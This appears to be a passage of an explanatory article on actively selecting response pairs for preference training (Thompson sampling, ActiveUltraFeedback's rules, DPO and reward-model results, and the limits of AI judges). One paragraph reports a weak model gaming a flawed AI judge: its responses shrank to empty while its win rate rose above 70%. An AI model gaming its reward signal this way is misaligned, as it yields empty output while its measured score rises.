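Another group of methods looks for good responses as well as informative labels. Thompson sampling draws one reward model at random from those that fit the data so far and picks the response that scores highest under it. Double Thompson sampling (DTS) does this twice to give the annotator two different responses to compare. A response that is probably mediocre but might be excellent will sometimes score highest, so the method keeps testing such responses until it can rule them out.

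In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, double Thompson sampling (DTS) with an epistemic neural network was the best method tested, and it needed far fewer queries than passive data collection to reach high performance. Boltzmann exploration, which picks responses at random but favours those with high estimated rewards, was the best of the methods that used a single reward model and no uncertainty estimate. DTS picks two responses that might each be the best, and these will often have similar rewards, although DTS doesn't specifically look for close pairs.

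*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Google DeepMind, reports a much larger reduction in the number of labels needed. With fewer than 20,000 labels, its method matched the performance of ordinary RLHF on 200,000. The paper extrapolates that a million labels would match ordinary RLHF on a billion. But choosing informative pairs accounts for only some of the tenfold reduction, because the method also updates the reward model and the language model continuously as labels arrive, and adds a small positive amount to each reinforcement signal.

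When pairs are labelled in batches, those that look most informative individually may all provide the same information. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) addresses this by combining a pair's epistemic uncertainty with a term that favours prompts unlike those already chosen. The D-optimal rule that Shen and colleagues proposed for reward models also accounts for this overlap.

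### How ActiveUltraFeedback chooses pairs

*ActiveUltraFeedback*, presented at ICML 2026, compares nine ways of choosing pairs within one pipeline. It takes the prompts from UltraFeedback and processes them 64 at a time:

1. Thirty open models from 12 families, with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, each answer the prompt.
2. An ensemble of 20 small heads on a frozen reward model estimates the reward of each answer. The standard deviation across the heads sets a plausible range around the estimate.
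3. A selection rule picks two of the thirty answers.
4. An AI judge, Qwen3-235B, scores both answers for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, and the one with the higher average becomes the chosen response.
5. The ensemble trains on the labels collected so far.

Three of the rules come from earlier work on choosing between uncertain options. InfoMax picks the pair with the widest range of plausible preference probabilities, whatever the quality of the answers. DTS picks two answers that might each be the best. MaxMinLCB picks the answer with the best worst-case result against all the others, then pairs it with the answer that gives that worst case.

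The researchers added two rules of their own, based on the delta learning hypothesis (Geng et al., 2025) that preference training depends less on how good the two responses are than on how far apart they are in quality. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws a plausible reward for every response and picks the response with the highest, then draws again and picks the one with the lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one response has the highest plausible probability of beating the other.

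Five made-up answers show how differently these rules behave:

| Answer | Estimated reward | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.8 to 3.2 |
| B | 2.8 | 2.6 to 3.0 |
| C | 0.5 | −1.0 to 2.0 |
| D | 0.0 | −1.5 to 1.5 |
| E | −3.0 | −3.3 to −2.7 |

InfoMax picks C and D, the pair whose win probability has by far the widest range. C beats D with probability 0.97 if C's reward is at the top of its range and D's is at the bottom, and with probability 0.08 in the reverse case. DTS picks A and B, because nothing else can plausibly be the best. MaxMinLCB also picks A and B. DeltaUCB picks A and E. DRTS picks A and E seven times in eight and B and E otherwise, because B's drawn reward sometimes exceeds A's.

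InfoMax and DTS both choose pairs with similar estimated rewards, InfoMax because it selects answers whose rewards the ensemble estimates with high uncertainty, and DTS because it selects two answers that are probably both good. DRTS and DeltaUCB look for pairs in which one answer is clearly better.

InfoMax is also a cruder measure of epistemic uncertainty than BALD, because it combines the range of scores that the heads give to each answer separately. A pair can rank high even when every head agrees on the difference between the two answers' scores, as with the bounds in *RewardUQ*. The training penalises heads whose scores drift away from zero, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. A poor result for InfoMax is therefore only weak evidence against choosing pairs by epistemic uncertainty.

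The other four methods don't use the ensemble:

- Random picks two answers at random.
- MaxMin has the judge score all thirty answers and takes the best and the worst.
- The original UltraFeedback method has the judge score four random answers, and pairs the best with one of the other three.
- DeltaQwen, from Geng and colleagues, always treats the answer of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as chosen and that of a 0.6-billion-parameter one as rejected, without asking a judge.

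### Different results for reward models and for DPO

The researchers trained a new reward model and a new DPO policy on each finished dataset, starting both from an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model. They tested the reward model on RewardBench 2 and the DPO policy on GSM8K, AlpacaEval 2, IFEval (instruction following) and TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods). Before this training, the scores were 29.0 on RewardBench 2 and 50.6 on average across the other four. The table gives the gains in points, along with the judge's average scores, from 1 to 5, for the responses each rule selected.

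| Rule | Chosen response | Rejected response | Gap | DPO gain | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.96 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| UltraFeedback method | 4.75 | 3.81 | 0.94 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| MaxMin | 4.93 | 1.61 | 3.32 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| DeltaQwen | 4.55 | 2.92 | 1.63 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.51 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| DTS | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.27 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 | 4.68 | 0.18 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
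| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | 2.78 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 2.59 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

For DPO, every rule with a wide gap did far better than every rule with a narrow one. The absolute quality of the answers mattered much less. InfoMax mostly chose answers from small, older models, whose quality was erratic, while even the rejected answers under DTS scored 4.58. But both rules had narrow gaps, and neither gave more than half the gain from random pairs. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs worked better than 60,000 random ones.

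For reward models, InfoMax did about as well as random choice. Its lead of 1.9 points in the table is just under the 2 points that the researchers treat as significant. When they repeated the comparison with three other sets of prompts, the average gain over all four sets was 28.7 points for InfoMax and 28.3 for random choice. The same uncertain pairs reduced DPO's gain by about two thirds but did not reduce the gain for reward models. DTS and MaxMinLCB, however, did clearly worse than random choice for reward models too. They pair excellent answers only with each other, so the reward model's training data contains few bad ones.

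DeltaQwen produced the best DPO result but by far the worst reward model. The researchers attribute the poor reward model to DeltaQwen's lack of variety. When the same model wins every comparison, a reward model can fit the labels by learning to recognise that model's style, which doesn't help much in ranking answers from other models.

The advantage of wide gaps is less certain for reward models than the table suggests. When the researchers repeated DRTS and DeltaUCB with five random seeds, the average reward-model gains were 27.7 and 28.2 points, level with the single run on random pairs. For each rule, they had tried 12 combinations of ensemble settings and kept the one with the best benchmark score, which may have inflated the main results. The DPO averages were also lower than in the table, at 11.4 and 10.1 points, but still more than twice the gain from random pairs.

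Much of the advantage seen with DPO also disappeared with other training methods. Under SimPO, random pairs gave a gain of 16.6 points, compared with 18.1 for DRTS and 17.5 for DeltaUCB, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between seeds. Under IPO, another relative of DPO, random pairs gave a gain of 12.3 points, DRTS 15.8 and DeltaUCB 12.6. InfoMax did badly with both methods, and under IPO its pairs reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 75.8% to 0.1%.

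Selecting pairs with wide gaps also requires some bad answers to choose from, so it helps little when a developer's candidates are all good. In a separate test with DPO, DRTS gained 11.2 points with all thirty models, 9.0 with only the five largest and five smallest, and 1.7 with only the fifteen largest.

Paying for labels on these pairs yields little information, because one can usually guess the answer. In the example above, the ensemble's estimates give A a 99.8% chance of beating E, so the expected information from the judge's verdict is about 0.03 bits. DeltaQwen uses no purchased labels at all, and it produced the best DPO model. DPO therefore seems to benefit mostly from which two responses the model sees, and relatively little from which one the judge prefers. The result supports choosing pairs with wide gaps for DPO, but it doesn't show that an annotation budget is best spent on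 clear comparisons. Training on the ensemble's predicted winners, without asking the judge, would show how much the labels add.

### When random choice is hard to beat

*Random Is Hard to Beat* tests selection in online DPO, where all the candidate responses come from the model being trained. Like Muldrew and colleagues' rule, its active rule takes the prompts with the highest entropy and then the pairs with the largest implicit margins, so neither tests close pairs. The researchers trained four models of 1.7 billion to 7 billion parameters to be harmless, helpful or good at following instructions, and ran each setting with three seeds. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, an old, weak reward model, to GPT-5.

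They found no consistent advantage for active choice. By my count, random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 of 27 comparisons, including all six in which a GPT-5 model was the judge. Many of the differences are small, but some are large. When GPT-5-mini judged harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B won 85% of comparisons against its starting model after training on random pairs and 66% after training on actively chosen ones. Yang and colleagues had also found that choosing the pairs with the largest margins was worse than choosing at random, so the newer result may reflect a problem with large margins in particular, and it gives no reason to think that a rule based on small margins would fail.

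Each cycle of selecting pairs and updating the model also took about 20 times as long with active choice, 181 seconds compared with 9. How much this matters depends on the price of a label. An AI judge labels quickly and cheaply, so saving a few of its labels is hardly worth the extra computing time. A company that pays doctors to compare medical answers might find the extra time trivial. The overhead also depends on the method. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, selection and ensemble training took 32 GPU hours, while generating the responses took 600.

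The clearest benefit of active choice was stability in one weak model, Gemma-2B. A model that trains against a flawed judge can learn to win without giving sensible answers. In one run, Gemma-2B's responses got shorter until all were empty, while its win rate rose above 70%. After harmlessness training on random pairs, its average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another. With active choice, it rose by 0.1 points and fell by 0.4, respectively.

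Each of these averages comes from only three runs. A fall of 9.6 points with a standard deviation of 15.9 is about what we would see if one run collapsed and the other two were fine. Random choice did better when Llama-3.2-3B learned to follow instructions with DeBERTa as the judge. Accuracy rose by 1.1 points on average with random pairs and fell by 9.4 with active choice. Over all 27 comparisons, average accuracy fell by more than 9 points six times with random choice and three times with active choice. Active choice may reduce the risk of collapse, but using a better judge is probably more reliable, since neither method led to a collapse with GPT-5 models as judges.

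### What AI judges leave untested

AI judges make these experiments affordable, but experiments that use them don't test the main objection to close pairs, which is that people label them inconsistently. When Muldrew and colleagues had GPT-4 label 50 pairs twice, it gave the same answer more than 90% of the time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who repeated their comparisons three days later preferred the same response only 68% of the time.

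The judge in *ActiveUltraFeedback* is even more decisive. When it wrote whole-number scores, it gave both responses the same total on 15% of a set of test pairs. *ActiveUltraFeedback* therefore averaged the digits from 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each, so that a response might score 4.31 instead of 4. This eliminated the ties and made the judge agree more often with UltraFeedback's existing labels. It also means that when people would be indifferent between two responses, the pair still gets a repeatable label, based on a difference in the decimals.

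Even so, the judge agreed with human preferences only 62.7% of the time on data from AlpacaEval. Some of the disagreement must arise because people disagree with each other, which a single judge can't reproduce. An experiment with one judge therefore can't show whether a selection rule would choose many pairs like the Moon pair, on which people have firm and opposite preferences. A judge that scores better on benchmarks also doesn't always give better training data. An 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 83.9% on RewardBench 2, compared with 74.4% for the judge that the researchers chose, but its labels led to much worse language models in their early tests.

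AI judges also spend about as much effort on a close pair as on a clear one. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they treated every label as equally expensive, although some pairs are harder for people to judge. The drift-diffusion model of response times gives a rough estimate of how much longer close pairs take. With the threshold set at 1, a decision takes 1 unit of time on average for an exact tie and 0.76 for a pair where 88% of people prefer the same response. If both pairs have equal feature contrast, a label on the tie carries 2.4 times as much Fisher information, or 1.8 times as much per unit of decision time. The extra time therefore reduces the advantage of close pairs but doesn't eliminate it, at least if annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and don't get tired or careless.

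Tests on human labels are rarer. Zhao and Jun ran one on HH-RLHF by hiding the stored labels and revealing them 50 at a time. They used a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to turn each response into features, trained a linear reward model on the revealed labels, and averaged the results over 50 random splits of the data.

Choosing the pairs with the smallest estimated reward differences did poorly at first and caught up later, probably because an early reward model can't yet reliably identify close pairs. D-optimal design started well but then improved little. The greedy rule gave the best predictions of held-out human preferences throughout. It scores each pair by subtracting the estimated reward difference from the half-width of that estimate's confidence interval, which favours pairs that may be close and whose reward differences are still uncertain.

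Zhao and Jun then used the reward models to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models favoured the greedy rule's picks over those of each of the other five methods, although some of the differences were within the margin of error.

This result is more encouraging than the one Gleave and Irving obtained with human labels. They could choose from only 16 random candidates at a time and retrained every layer of their network. Zhao and Jun chose from the whole pool and trained only a linear layer, which makes the confidence intervals far more reliable. But HH-RLHF has only one label per pair, so Zhao and Jun couldn't collect more labels for the closest pairs, and they didn't train a language model with the resulting rewards.
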